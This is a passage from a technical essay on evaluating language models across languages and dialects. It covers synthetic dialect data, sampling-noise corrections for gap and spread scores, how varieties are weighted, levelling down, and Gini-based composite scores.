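The rules seem to capture most of the words that identify a region, but less of what a model needs to interpret a whole sentence. The comparison somewhat favours the synthetic data, because one model was trained on 26,600 synthetic examples and the other on 8,600 real ones.

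Han also found that rule-based testing can badly overstate the value of synthetic data. When the models had to write in a given region's dialect, synthetic data produced 119% of the gain from real data on a score based on a list of regional words. The conversion rules could produce every word on that list. When the model's output was compared with sentences by real speakers, the figure was only 72%. Han then withheld a fifth of the listed words from the rules and trained a new model. On those words, the synthetic share of the gain fell from 92% to 8%, while the three measures that did not use the list rose slightly. An evaluator who makes the training data and the test from the same rules may therefore measure little more than whether the model has learned the rules.

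Synthetic data can help with real dialect. Qwen3-8B correctly identified the variety of 38.9% of natural English texts, and 58.3% after Oh and colleagues trained it on their synthetic conversations. They had removed texts with obvious clues such as place names. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) reports that artificial dialect speech improved the translation of real German dialect speech by 0.9 BLEU points more than artificial standard speech did. It had no noticeable effect in Chinese.

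### Japanese dialects in text and speech

Mizumoto and colleagues tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on written Japanese dialects, then connected each model to a speech encoder and tested it on recordings. The models kept 73% to 86% of their BLEU score for standard Japanese on written dialect and 64% to 78% on spoken dialect. Dialects that were hard for a model in writing tended to be hard in speech too, with a correlation of 0.85 between the written and spoken percentages. Much of the weakness in speech therefore probably comes from the underlying language model, though the encoder adds to it. Training the encoder as well improved results for most dialects, especially Tsugaru, one of the hardest.

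LLMJP, a model built for Japanese, had the best ratios on speech, 0.78 on both sets of sentences, but it was the worst at translating speech, with a BLEU score of 0.16 on dialect. Its ratios were high because it also did poorly on standard speech. Swallow had lower ratios, 0.77 and 0.71, but higher BLEU scores on dialect speech, 0.23 and 0.22.

The speech baseline is imperfect because Mizumoto and colleagues had no recordings of the sentences in standard Japanese and generated them with text-to-speech software. The ratio therefore compares a human voice speaking dialect with a synthetic voice speaking the standard. For some dialects it was well above 1, which they attributed to the synthetic voice.

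The ratio also depends on the scoring method. On the second set of written sentences, Llama's ratio was 0.73 with BLEU and 0.90 with BLEURT, which uses a language model to compare meanings. Either the translations kept the meaning better than the wording, or BLEURT gives substantial scores even to poor translations, which would raise the ratio as lucky guesses do on a multiple-choice test.

Adding dialect recordings to the training data raised most of the ratios. However, the standard scores also moved, by up to about 0.02 in either direction, and a ratio can rise because the standard score falls. If a model's dialect score stays at 0.21 while its standard score drops from 0.30 to 0.28, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.75 with no benefit to dialect speakers.

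### Understanding a dialect and answering in it

The gaps so far measure how well a model handles dialect in its input. Models tend to be worse at writing in a dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues found larger performance gaps when systems translated from English into a dialect than in the other direction. A system may understand unfamiliar forms in its input, but to write in the dialect it has to choose those less common forms itself.

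*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference by training three small open models, first on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English and then on example replies. The last stage was preference training, which rewards the model for some replies over others. In one version of the experiment, the last two stages targeted a single variety: Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

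The first two stages largely determined the scores on tests with dialect input. The third stage, preference training, usually changed these scores little, though it visibly changed how the models wrote. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on VALUE, an AAVE version of a standard language-understanding test called GLUE, rose from 56.1% to 65.6% over the first two stages of the broad training. After preference training, it was between 64.8% and 66.2%, depending on the method. Some scores changed more in the third stage, such as one model's score for identifying varieties, which fell from 26.4% to 13.7%.

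Two people per variety compared replies from Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which version produced them. The table shows how often they judged the first version more dialectal, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the variety, against the ordinary chat model | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Preference training for one variety, against broad preference training | 34% | 71% | 85% |
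| Preference training for one variety, against fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

The last two rows use GRPO, which rewarded replies for containing dialect features from the eWAVE atlas. GRPO increased the number of these features more than the other two methods did, but people did not find its replies clearly more dialectal than those of the fine-tuned model. In a direct comparison of the three methods, an LLM judge rated GRPO's replies the least dialectal for every variety. As with the Korean word list, the model learned to include the listed features without sounding much more like a speaker of the dialect.

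These results show that training can change a model's writing while barely changing its test scores, so tests with dialect input cannot replace tests of dialect output. They are weaker evidence that understanding a dialect and writing it are separate abilities inside the model. VALUE covers AAVE, which none of the models targeted, and the tests in the three target varieties covered only sentiment and sarcasm. The human judgments cover 25 prompts and one model, and agreement between the two Australian annotators was barely above chance.

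The same experiment shows that a gap can shrink with little improvement on the dialect. Llama scored 52.9% on GLUE and 43.2% on VALUE before training, a gap of 9.7 points. After the broad version of the first two stages, it scored 49.3% and 43.8%, a gap of 5.5 points. Its standard English score fell by 3.6 points, while its AAVE score rose by only 0.6 points.

Oh and colleagues tested a separate ability, recognising dialects. They gave 17 models conversations in nine national varieties of English and asked them to name the variety or pick the reply that matched it. The strongest models were right about 70% of the time on both tasks. No model reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 named it correctly 33% of the time and called it American 31% of the time. Oh and colleagues suggest that such mistakes lead to worse answers for speakers of these varieties, but their test doesn't measure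 this. A model may well answer a Canadian's question correctly without knowing where the person is from.

A model that recognises a dialect does not have to imitate it. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should at least have the option of a reply in their own variety. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues wanted models to avoid up to 90% of a variety's grammatical features, such as the filler "like", even when users write that way. Native speakers of six varieties then compared replies limited to the features the linguists had approved for models with replies that used the full grammar of users. They preferred the limited replies in 81% of cases and the full-grammar replies in 4%.

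## Sampling error in spread and gap scores

A model that is equally good in every language will still get different scores on a test of limited length. If it has a 50% chance of answering any item correctly, it will get 125 of 250 items right on average, but it might get 131 right in one language and 118 in another. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy, which is what the model would score on an unlimited supply of similar items:

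standard error = square root of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items]

At 50% accuracy on 250 items, it is 3.2 percentage points.

Sampling errors in different languages tend to cancel in the average accuracy. They can't cancel in a spread score, because the variance squares each language's distance from the average and the mean absolute deviation drops its sign, so error in either direction raises the score. The best-minus-worst gap goes further and tends to select the languages with the largest upward and downward errors. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studies such scores for demographic groups, where the mathematics is the same. The paper proves that the variance and the mean absolute deviation overstate the true differences on average, and finds the same in simulations of the other common measures, including the best-minus-worst gap.

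The table shows what noise alone produces when true accuracy is 50% everywhere and each column has separate items. Results are in percentage points.

| Items per column | Standard deviation | Average best-minus-worst gap, ten languages | Average absolute gap, standard and dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| 940 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The last column is calculated from the standard error. The difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.5 points with 250 items. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.6 points, so a model with no dialect gap would have a dialectal consistency score of about 96.4% on average.

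Sampling noise inflates small gaps most. With 250 items per variety, a true gap of 2 points produces an average measured absolute gap of 3.9, a true gap of 5 produces 5.6, and a true gap of 10 produces almost exactly 10. Closing a 2-point gap completely would lower the average measured gap only from 3.9 to 3.6.

The bias also depends on how an evaluator divides a fixed number of items among languages. If 5,000 items are split across ten languages, each gets 500, and noise alone produces a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With a hundred languages, each gets 50 and the standard deviation rises to 7.1 points, so the same model would look less even across languages.

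### Subtracting the noise

The variance has a simple correction. A language's measured distance from the average is its true distance plus an error. Squaring the sum gives the squared true distance, the squared error, and a product of the two that averages out to zero because errors are as often positive as negative. If the languages have separate items, and the variance is calculated by dividing by one less than the number of languages, then

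expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Lum and colleagues therefore estimate the true variance by subtraction:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items]

Suppose a model gets 115, 120, 125, 130 and 135 items right out of 250 in five languages. Its accuracies run from 46% to 54%, and their variance is 10 squared percentage points. The average squared standard error is also almost exactly 10, so the corrected variance is close to zero. The 8-point gap between the best and worst language is no larger than sampling noise would usually produce.

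The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used it. When the corrected variance is negative, they usually report zero, but this doesn't prove that the model is equally good in every language. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against both mistaking random variation for bias and overlooking small but real disparities.

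When the true spread is large, the correction hardly matters. NeMo's accuracies in the ten standard varieties of the toxicity study have a standard deviation of 11.8 points (dividing by nine), and subtracting the noise for 940 separate statements lowers it to 11.7. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on reading questions in 12 languages and also found a large spread, with a standard deviation between languages of 5 to 12 points and noise within a language averaging 0.7 to 1.5.

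Sampling error matters much more for Aya-23. Its accuracies in the nine standard varieties other than English have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Noise from 940 separate statements would account for nearly half of that variance, and removing it lowers the standard deviation to 1.7 points.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

A corrected variance is still an estimate, so it needs an interval, which is usually computed with the bootstrap. A program draws items at random from the test results, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size. It computes the score on that sample and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these scores.

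This works for an average, because the resampled averages scatter around the observed one, but it fails for a variance, because each resample adds more noise to what is already in the data. In the five-language example, the noise in the data adds about 10 squared points to the variance, and resampling adds about 10 more. If the true variance is zero, the resampled variances will centre on about 20. Subtracting the usual correction from each one leaves them centred on about 10, so the interval can exclude the true value.

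The double correction of Lum and colleagues subtracts both rounds. For an accuracy y* in a resample, based on n items, the term to average over the languages and subtract is

2 × y*(1 − y*) ÷ n − y*(1 − y*) ÷ n²

The first part is twice the usual squared standard error. The second part is a small adjustment, because accuracies in the original sample vary slightly less around their own average than around the true average. At 50% accuracy and 250 items, the whole term is 19.96 squared points.

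To test the intervals, they simulated 5,000 items divided among 100 groups, 1,000 times for each of four situations. The situations combined two patterns of true accuracy (80% in every group, or ranging evenly from 10% to 90%) with two patterns of group size (50 items each, or between 10 and 90). A good 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of runs.

| True accuracies | Items per group | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
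|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In the third row, the true variance is 0.055 and sampling error adds only about 0.004, or 7%. But the bootstrap doubles this shift, and with 100 groups the interval is so narrow that it misses the true variance in most runs. Coverage is above 95% in the top two rows partly because the true variance is zero and estimates can't be negative, so an interval can miss only by being too high.

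The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared the share of high earners it identified in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they were consistent with equal performance. The smallest age group had 0.1% of the people in the test set, or about 15.

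### What parallel items change

These calculations all assume separate items in each language. On a parallel test, a hard problem tends to be hard in every language, so a test that happens to contain many hard problems lowers the scores in all languages together. This affects the average accuracy but not the differences between languages.

A model of test scores from Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, makes this precise. It describes several models answering the same questions, but it works equally well for one model answering in several languages:

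score on an item in a language = overall average + language effect + item effect + leftover error

Every column contains the same items, so the average item effect is the same in each column and drops out when an evaluator subtracts the overall average. Only the leftover error can create false differences:

expected observed variance = true variance + variance of the leftover error ÷ number of items

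If accuracy is similar in all languages and r is the correlation between scores on the same item in two languages, the noise term becomes

adjusted noise = (1 − r) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items

When r is 0, this is the formula for separate items. When r is 1, the model gets the same items right in every language, so the differences have no noise. If accuracies or correlations vary, the general version is the average squared standard error minus the average covariance between the accuracies of two languages.

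If the test is parallel, subtracting the noise expected for separate items therefore removes some of the true spread. In this example, the true standard deviation is 3 points, accuracy is close to 50%, and there are 250 items. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| Correlation r | Actual noise | Expected observed variance | After subtracting 10 | Resulting standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
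| 0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.28 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The value of 0.28 comes from published results in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which gives the standard error of average accuracy on MGSM for Anthropic models. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the ten versions of each problem gave 1.62. The ratio of the squared errors is 3.55, which should equal 1 + 9r, so r is about 0.28. This correlation nearly doubles the standard error of the average but makes estimates of the differences between languages more precise.

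One correlation won't suit every pair of languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the answers of 102 models to estimate how hard each MGSM problem was in each of 11 languages. The correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings averaged 0.50, but was 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu. These figures describe difficulty across many models, so they can't replace r in the formula, but they suggest that an average r would overstate the noise in a German–Russian gap and understate it in a French–Telugu one. They are also evidence against the assumption in *The Masked Advantage* (2026) that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty.

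An evaluator with item-level results doesn't have to estimate r. Repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, produces a ratio called F, which is the observed variance divided by the adjusted noise. The correction is then

corrected variance = observed variance × (1 − 1/F)

Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on the same 1,497 exam questions. The F statistic was 4.45 when the analysis accounted for the shared questions and 2.90 when it did not. The estimated share of the variance between the models due to noise was 22% in the first analysis and 34% in the second, although the data were the same.

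F also tests whether any differences exist, which is safer than testing every pair. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs separately found at least one false difference in 19% of cases, compared with 5% for the F-test. Ten languages have 45 pairs, so an evaluator who searches them for a significant gap without adjusting for the number of tests is likely to find one. Because answers marked right or wrong only roughly fit the F-test's assumptions, Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with a rank-based test.

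### Resampling whole items

To get an interval from a parallel test, an evaluator should resample items, keeping each item's results in all languages together. This preserves any correlations between languages. Resampling each language separately would break them and usually make the intervals for differences too wide.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* follows this approach, using the same resampled items for all 25 models and all languages. Accuracy in the other languages was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.0. The loss was between 6.7 and 8.7 points in Tamil and between 1.0 and 2.3 in Malay. An ordinary bootstrap is suitable because these losses are signed, so errors can cancel. The paper warns that results for a single test in a single language are noisy because each uses at most 100 items.

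Resampling whole rows still adds a second round of noise to a variance, so the correction is to subtract roughly twice the adjusted noise term from each resampled variance. Lum and colleagues tested their double correction only on groups with separate items, so checking its coverage on parallel tests would require a separate simulation.

### Are the dialect gaps of 2024 larger than noise?

In the toxicity study, Phi-3 and Aya-23 had dialectal scores of 98.2% and 98.5%, with each cluster counting equally. These correspond to average absolute gaps of 1.8 and 1.5 points. Most varieties had 940 statements. With that many separate statements per variety and accuracy of about 50%, a model with no true dialect gap would show an average measured gap of 1.8 points from noise alone, and so score 98.2%.

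The statements were parallel, however, so the actual noise was probably lower. It depends on how many statements the model labels correctly in one variety and wrongly in the other, which are the items McNemar's test uses. If there is no true gap, the standard error of the measured gap is √(d/n), where d is the share of these statements and n is the total number of statements.

| Share of statements that change between right and wrong | Average absolute gap from noise | Dialectal score with no true gap |
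|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 points | 98.2% |
| 30% | 1.4 points | 98.6% |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 98.8% |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 99.2% |

Faisal and colleagues published accuracies but not this share, so we can't tell whether their scores reflect a real gap. If one statement in five changed, noise would explain most of Aya-23's average gap, but if only one in ten did, a good part of the gap would probably be real. Unreadable replies further increase the noise because they leave fewer statements for calculating each accuracy.

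Consistent gaps across the dialects in a cluster are weak evidence of a real difference, because every gap is measured from the same baseline. Phi-3 scored higher on 19 of the 23 Finnish dialects than on standard Finnish, by an average of 1.0 point over all 23. If its standard Finnish score were slightly low by chance, all 23 gaps would shift in favor of dialect. The standard error of that score alone is 1.6 points, without a correction for parallel items.

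Some gaps in the study are too large for sampling error to explain. Each of NeMo's losses on Finnish dialects is more than four times the standard error for separate statements. Phi-3's largest loss on an English dialect, 5.6 points for Hong Kong English, is about 2.4 times the standard error. This loss is probably real too, but that is less certain because it is the largest of ten.

With the item-level results, an evaluator could estimate how large a gap noise alone would produce. They would randomly swap the standard and dialect results for each statement, recalculate the average absolute gap, and repeat this many times. If the observed gap were larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, noise would be an unlikely explanation. The evaluator could also correct a squared gap by subtracting the squared standard error of the difference, which is the amount noise adds on average.

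### Repeated runs and the choice of languages

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

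When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise (random variation in the answers) was usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions), because the models shared much of the questions' difficulty and it cancelled out. Sälevä and colleagues found the opposite for the scores of single models, which have no such cancellation. The choice of questions contributed 0.6 to 1.2 points of noise on average, and repeated runs contributed 0.4 to 0.8. A gap between languages on parallel items resembles Wang's comparisons, so prediction noise may account for much of its noise.

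Running the model several times and averaging the results for each item reduces only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs cut the variance of a score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the data noise. Using the variation between runs as the whole margin of error is also a mistake, because every run contains the same questions.

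The choice of test languages adds uncertainty if a score is meant to describe languages outside the test. Sälevä and colleagues compared systems that find names in text, using 61 data sets in 51 languages. One system led another by an average of 10.2 points, which was about 24 standard errors when the data sets were treated as fixed. When they repeatedly drew ten data sets at random, the same lead was only 2.5 standard errors.

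## Reducing fairness across languages to one number

A reader who sees NeMo's dialectal score of 91.75% may conclude that the model treats dialect speakers almost as well as everyone else. Even with perfect marking and unlimited test items, that conclusion would depend on four further claims:

1. The test covers the communities that will use the model.
2. The task matters to those communities.
3. The score gives each variety the right weight.
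4. Fairness requires equal accuracy.

### Who and what the test covers

Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, argue that the world has too many languages and cultures for fairness data sets to cover them all. Even officially recognised languages can be missing from test data. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, studied English and the 22 officially recognised languages of India, which almost 97% of the population speak. Their test of whether one sentence follows from another existed in only three of the 23: English, Hindi and Urdu.

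Models probably do worse in the missing languages. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages, sorted into five tiers by how much data exists for each. The models averaged 42.1% in the lowest tier and 69.6% in the highest, and the tiers stayed in the same order after they adjusted for differences between the tests. An evaluator can therefore get a high consistency score by leaving out the languages in which the model does poorly.

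One score per language can also hide differences among that language's speakers. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, had people of different genders and native languages fill in missing words, and compared three older models with each group. The models matched the groups almost equally well in Spanish but very unequally in German. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) warns that claims of equal quality across languages depend on choices that researchers often don't report. It recommends publishing the test conditions and the rule for including inputs.

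The choice of task matters as much as the choice of languages. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, note that a predictive keyboard or speech recognition may be far more useful to speakers of some languages than the grammatical and logical tasks in standard tests. Toxicity ratings matter to people whose posts a platform moderates, but they are weak evidence of how well a model answers a medical question in dialect.

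Results on one task may not carry over to another. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' tests, overall differences between models explained 66.7% of the variance in scores on knowledge and understanding. On reasoning they explained only 12.7%, while 46.3% came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests. A model's average over several reasoning tests is therefore a poor guide to its result on any one of them.

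Equal scores may not mean equal quality. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) notes that automatic translation scores are not comparable between target languages. For each target language, it therefore ranked the 20 source languages and gave them points, from 0 for the worst to 19 for the best. If a model translated equally well from all of them, each source language would average about 9.5 points. Ranking solves this problem but discards the size of the differences, so a source language that narrowly comes last gets the same 0 as one that comes last by a wide margin.

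### How much each variety counts

NeMo's dialectal score is 91.75% when Faisal and colleagues weight all 50 dialects equally and 94.0% when they weight the ten clusters equally. The table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows where the gaps come from.

| Cluster | Dialects | Average absolute gap | Share of total gap, dialects equal | Share of total gap, clusters equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
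| Finnish | 23 | 12.5 | 70% | 21% |
| English | 10 | 3.9 | 10% | 7% |
| Arabic | 8 | 4.3 | 8% | 7% |
| Turkic | 2 | 8.3 | 4% | 14% |
| Latvian | 1 | 14.0 | 3% | 23% |
| Other five clusters | 6 | 3.3 | 5% | 28% |

Finnish dominates the first average because the conversion software offers 23 Finnish dialects. If it had offered only five, with the same average gap, the score would have been 94.2%. Conversion errors may also account for part of the Finnish gap. Weighting clusters equally has the opposite drawback, because East Latvian, a single dialect in machine translation, then contributes more to the total gap than all 23 Finnish dialects together.

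A third option is to weight by speakers. Khanuja and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable exponent:

weight of a language = speakers^τ ÷ sum of speakers^τ over all languages

When τ is 0, all languages have equal weight, and when τ is 1, they are weighted by their number of speakers. In the paper's data, Hindi has 692 million speakers in India and Bodo has 1.6 million. With τ at 1, Hindi gets 44% of the weight and Bodo 0.1%. At 0.5, Hindi gets 18% and Bodo 0.9%, and at 0, each gets 4.3%. If a model's accuracy in Bodo fell from 80% to zero, the average would drop by 3.5 points with τ at 0 but by less than 0.1 points with τ at 1.

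We can roughly weight NeMo's score by number of speakers, using 1.5 billion for English, 1.2 billion for Chinese, 400 million for Arabic, 280 million for Bengali and 180 million for the other six clusters together.

| Weighting | Weight of Finnish | NeMo's dialectal score |
|---|---|---|
| Each dialect equally | 46% | 91.75% |
| Each cluster equally | 10% | 94.0% |
| By speakers of the whole cluster | under 1% | about 96% |

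Many of these people speak none of the tested dialects, so counts of dialect speakers would be better, but such counts are often unavailable. Even counts for whole languages are imprecise. Khanuja and colleagues add up first-, second- and third-language speakers, so they can count one person three times.

Weighting languages by their number of speakers helps measure how well a model serves a typical user, while equal weights are better for checking whether it neglects any community. Choudhury and Deshpande found no multilingual study that used a weighted average, and suggest this is because weights are hard to determine and justify. But a plain average also has weights, which depend on how many varieties are in the test. In the toxicity study, NeMo comes last of the three models whether dialects or clusters count equally, trailing the other two by more than 6 points in the first case and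 more than 4 in the second.

### Levelling down

Suppose the developer of Aya-23 lowered its accuracy in standard English from 61.2% to 51.7%, the level of its next-best standard variety, and changed nothing else.

| | Original Aya-23 | With worse English |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy in the worst language | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 1 − variance | 99.81% | 99.95% |
| Best-minus-worst gap | 15.6 points | 6.1 points |
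| Languages below four-fifths of the best | 5 | 0 |

Every measure of equality improves, although English speakers are worse off and nobody is better off. The last row counts the languages that score below 80% of the best one, a rule from *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), a study of hidden marks that identify machine-written text. Worsening the best language lowers this threshold, which can put all the other languages above it.

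Dialect scores have the same flaw. NeMo's accuracy is 53.7% in standard Finnish and averages 41.2% across Finnish dialects. If its accuracy in standard Finnish fell to 41.2%, its overall dialectal score would rise from 91.75% to about 96.9%.

Philosophers call this kind of change levelling down. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, used it against the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, because it would remove an inequality, even though it would not help people who are already blind. Egalitarians who also care how well off people are can answer that the change would still be worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this does not meet the objection, which is to the claim that levelling down is better in any way. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians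 can resist the objection without giving up or seriously revising their view.

An evaluator does not have to settle that dispute. Parfit and the egalitarians who also value well-being can agree that the change to Aya-23 makes things worse overall, even though it raises a score based only on spread.

The problem also arises in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that methods for equalising a system's performance between groups often make it worse for the better-served groups, even when this doesn't help the others. This can happen without the developer intending it. When training narrowed Llama's gap between standard English and AAVE, most of the change came from a lower score in standard English. Lum and colleagues add that developers misled by sampling noise may correct a model that needs no correction and make it worse for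 every group.

The case for equal accuracy across languages is stronger when people compete. If an automatic grader ranks job applicants who write in different languages, its errors in one language can make an applicant lose a place to someone else. Even then, the evaluator would have to show that lower accuracy for some applicants made the competition fairer.

### Looking at the worst-served language

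Choudhury and Deshpande recommend considering the model with the highest accuracy in its worst language, a rule they take from the philosopher John Rawls. If one model is at least as good as another in every language, the choice between them is easy. Otherwise researchers usually compare average accuracies, which requires deciding how much weight each language gets. Whatever the right weights turn out to be, a model's average can't be lower than its accuracy in its worst language, and it equals that accuracy when that language gets all the weight.

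If two models tie on their worst language, the rule compares their second-worst languages, then their third-worst, and so on. The two versions of Aya-23 tie in nine languages, and the original wins because it is better in English. A model therefore can't rank higher by doing worse in its stronger languages.

Choudhury and Deshpande applied the rule to published results for older models, including XLM-R and MMTE. Scores run from 0 to 100.

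| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, worst language | MMTE, average | MMTE, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For parts of speech, the rule's choice of MMTE is well justified, because MMTE's average is only 0.3 points lower and its score in its worst language is 27 points higher. For names, the rule also selects MMTE, but both models are useless in their worst language, and MMTE's score there is 2.6 points higher while its average is 7.1 points lower.

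The worst result is also the most likely to be low because of bad luck or a faulty test. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking outlying languages before applying the rule and excluding any with an unreliable test set. Evaluators should report any exclusion, because dropping the worst language is the easiest way to improve the score.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a related option, a minimum acceptable rate, as a way of levelling up. Every group must reach the minimum, and groups already above it can stay there. The choice of minimum can decide the result. Across the ten standard varieties, NeMo falls below a 45% minimum in two and Aya-23 in none. If the minimum is 50%, NeMo still fails in two, but Aya-23 fails in six.

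### The Gini coefficient and composite scores

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income. Applied to languages, it is

Gini = average absolute difference between two languages ÷ (2 × average accuracy)

where the average covers all pairs, including each language paired with itself. For accuracies of 80% and 40%, the four differences are 0, 40, 40 and 0, which average 20, and the Gini is 20 ÷ 120 = 0.167. It is 0 when all languages score the same and approaches 1 when one of many languages has all the accuracy.

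Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient partly because moving accuracy from a strong language to a weak one always lowers it, and adding languages with zero accuracy raises it. They counted languages without test data as zero, which gave the best models a Gini of about 0.76. That figure mostly reflects missing tests. If a model did equally well in three of 23 languages and scored zero in the rest, its Gini would be 1 − 3/23 = 0.87. On the sentence test, which existed in three languages, the values were 0.87 and 0.88. When only tested languages were counted, the models' Gini averaged between 0.035 and 0.101 over the four tasks. Counting an untested language as zero draws attention to neglected languages, but a model may work well in a language that nobody has tested.

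Like the coefficient of variation, the Gini stays the same if every accuracy halves. On the knowledge and understanding tests of Uppadhyay and colleagues, Sarvam 30B had a lower Gini than Qwen3.5 4B (0.110 against 0.118), although its average accuracy was 35.4% and Qwen's was 52.5%. A model can also have a low Gini and a large gap between languages. The model with the lowest Gini in the study (0.064) still had a gap between its best and worst languages equal to 36% of its average score.

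A composite combines level and spread. Uppadhyay and colleagues report one from the economist Amartya Sen:

composite = average accuracy × (1 − Gini)

This is the same as a weighted average in which worse languages count more. If n languages are in order from worst to best, the language in place i has a weight of

(2 × (n − i) + 1) ÷ n²

With ten languages, the worst has 19% of the weight, the next 17%, and so on down to 1% for the best. All the weights are positive, so lower accuracy in any language lowers the composite. The table shows this for the ten standard varieties in the toxicity study.

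| | NeMo | Aya-23 | Aya-23 with worse English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 51.8% | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy in the worst language | 27.1% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Gini | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| Composite | 46.2% | 47.6% | 47.5% |

NeMo has the higher average, but Aya-23 has the higher composite. Whether that is the right order depends on the composite's weights, which few readers would notice in the formula. Under these weights, one extra point in the worst of ten languages makes up for a loss of up to 19 points in the best. Someone who would give the worst language more or less weight needs a different composite.

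In practice, this choice can change which model ranks first. On the reasoning tests in *DEPART*, Aya Expanse 32B had the highest average (67.7%), Sarvam 105B the lowest Gini (0.075) and Qwen3.5 122B the highest composite (60.2%). The paper highlights Sarvam's composite of 59.9% as the best, but the published figure for Qwen is slightly higher. Composites this close give an evaluator little reason to choose one of these models over another.

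### The case for a single score

The results behind *DEPART* include 2,030 accuracies, one for each of seven models on each of 290 combinations of test and language. That is too many to compare the models by reading a table. Lum and colleagues point out that a developer may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models and must decide which to keep, which to correct and whether to release any of them. Bar charts for every group do not make those decisions easier.

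Researchers who don't summarise their results in one number still have to weight the languages when they choose between models. Choudhury and Deshpande describe a researcher whose model A beats model B in ten languages, loses in three and ties in two. Picking either model gives some languages priority over others. A formula at least makes those priorities public. If the researcher fixes it before testing, it also prevents them from choosing whichever languages favour their own model.

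These are good reasons for having a rule, but a rule can use more than one number. An evaluator can require a minimum accuracy in every variety and then choose the model with the highest average among those that pass. With thousands of candidates, a summary score can reduce the list to a handful, and people can then read the full tables for those models. Disagreement between scores helps identify the models for which the choice of weights matters.

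A threshold on a consistency score alone is harder to defend. Lum and colleagues, who favour summary scores, warn that small measured disparities do not guarantee a fair system. The measurements also cannot show whether a disparity is acceptable or whether the evaluator compared the right groups.

Publishing several scores lets a developer advertise the most flattering one, though naming the main score in advance limits this. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* fixed its grouping of languages into families before the analysis. It reports the result for every language, the mean and minimum, the four-fifths count, and an inequality index that splits into differences within and between families. Six of the families contain only one language, so even a random regrouping would put nearly 70% of the inequality between families. The study therefore compares the actual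 share with the shares from all 4,620 possible regroupings that keep the family sizes. Without that comparison, a reader might take a share of 70% as evidence that language family matters.

### A reporting format

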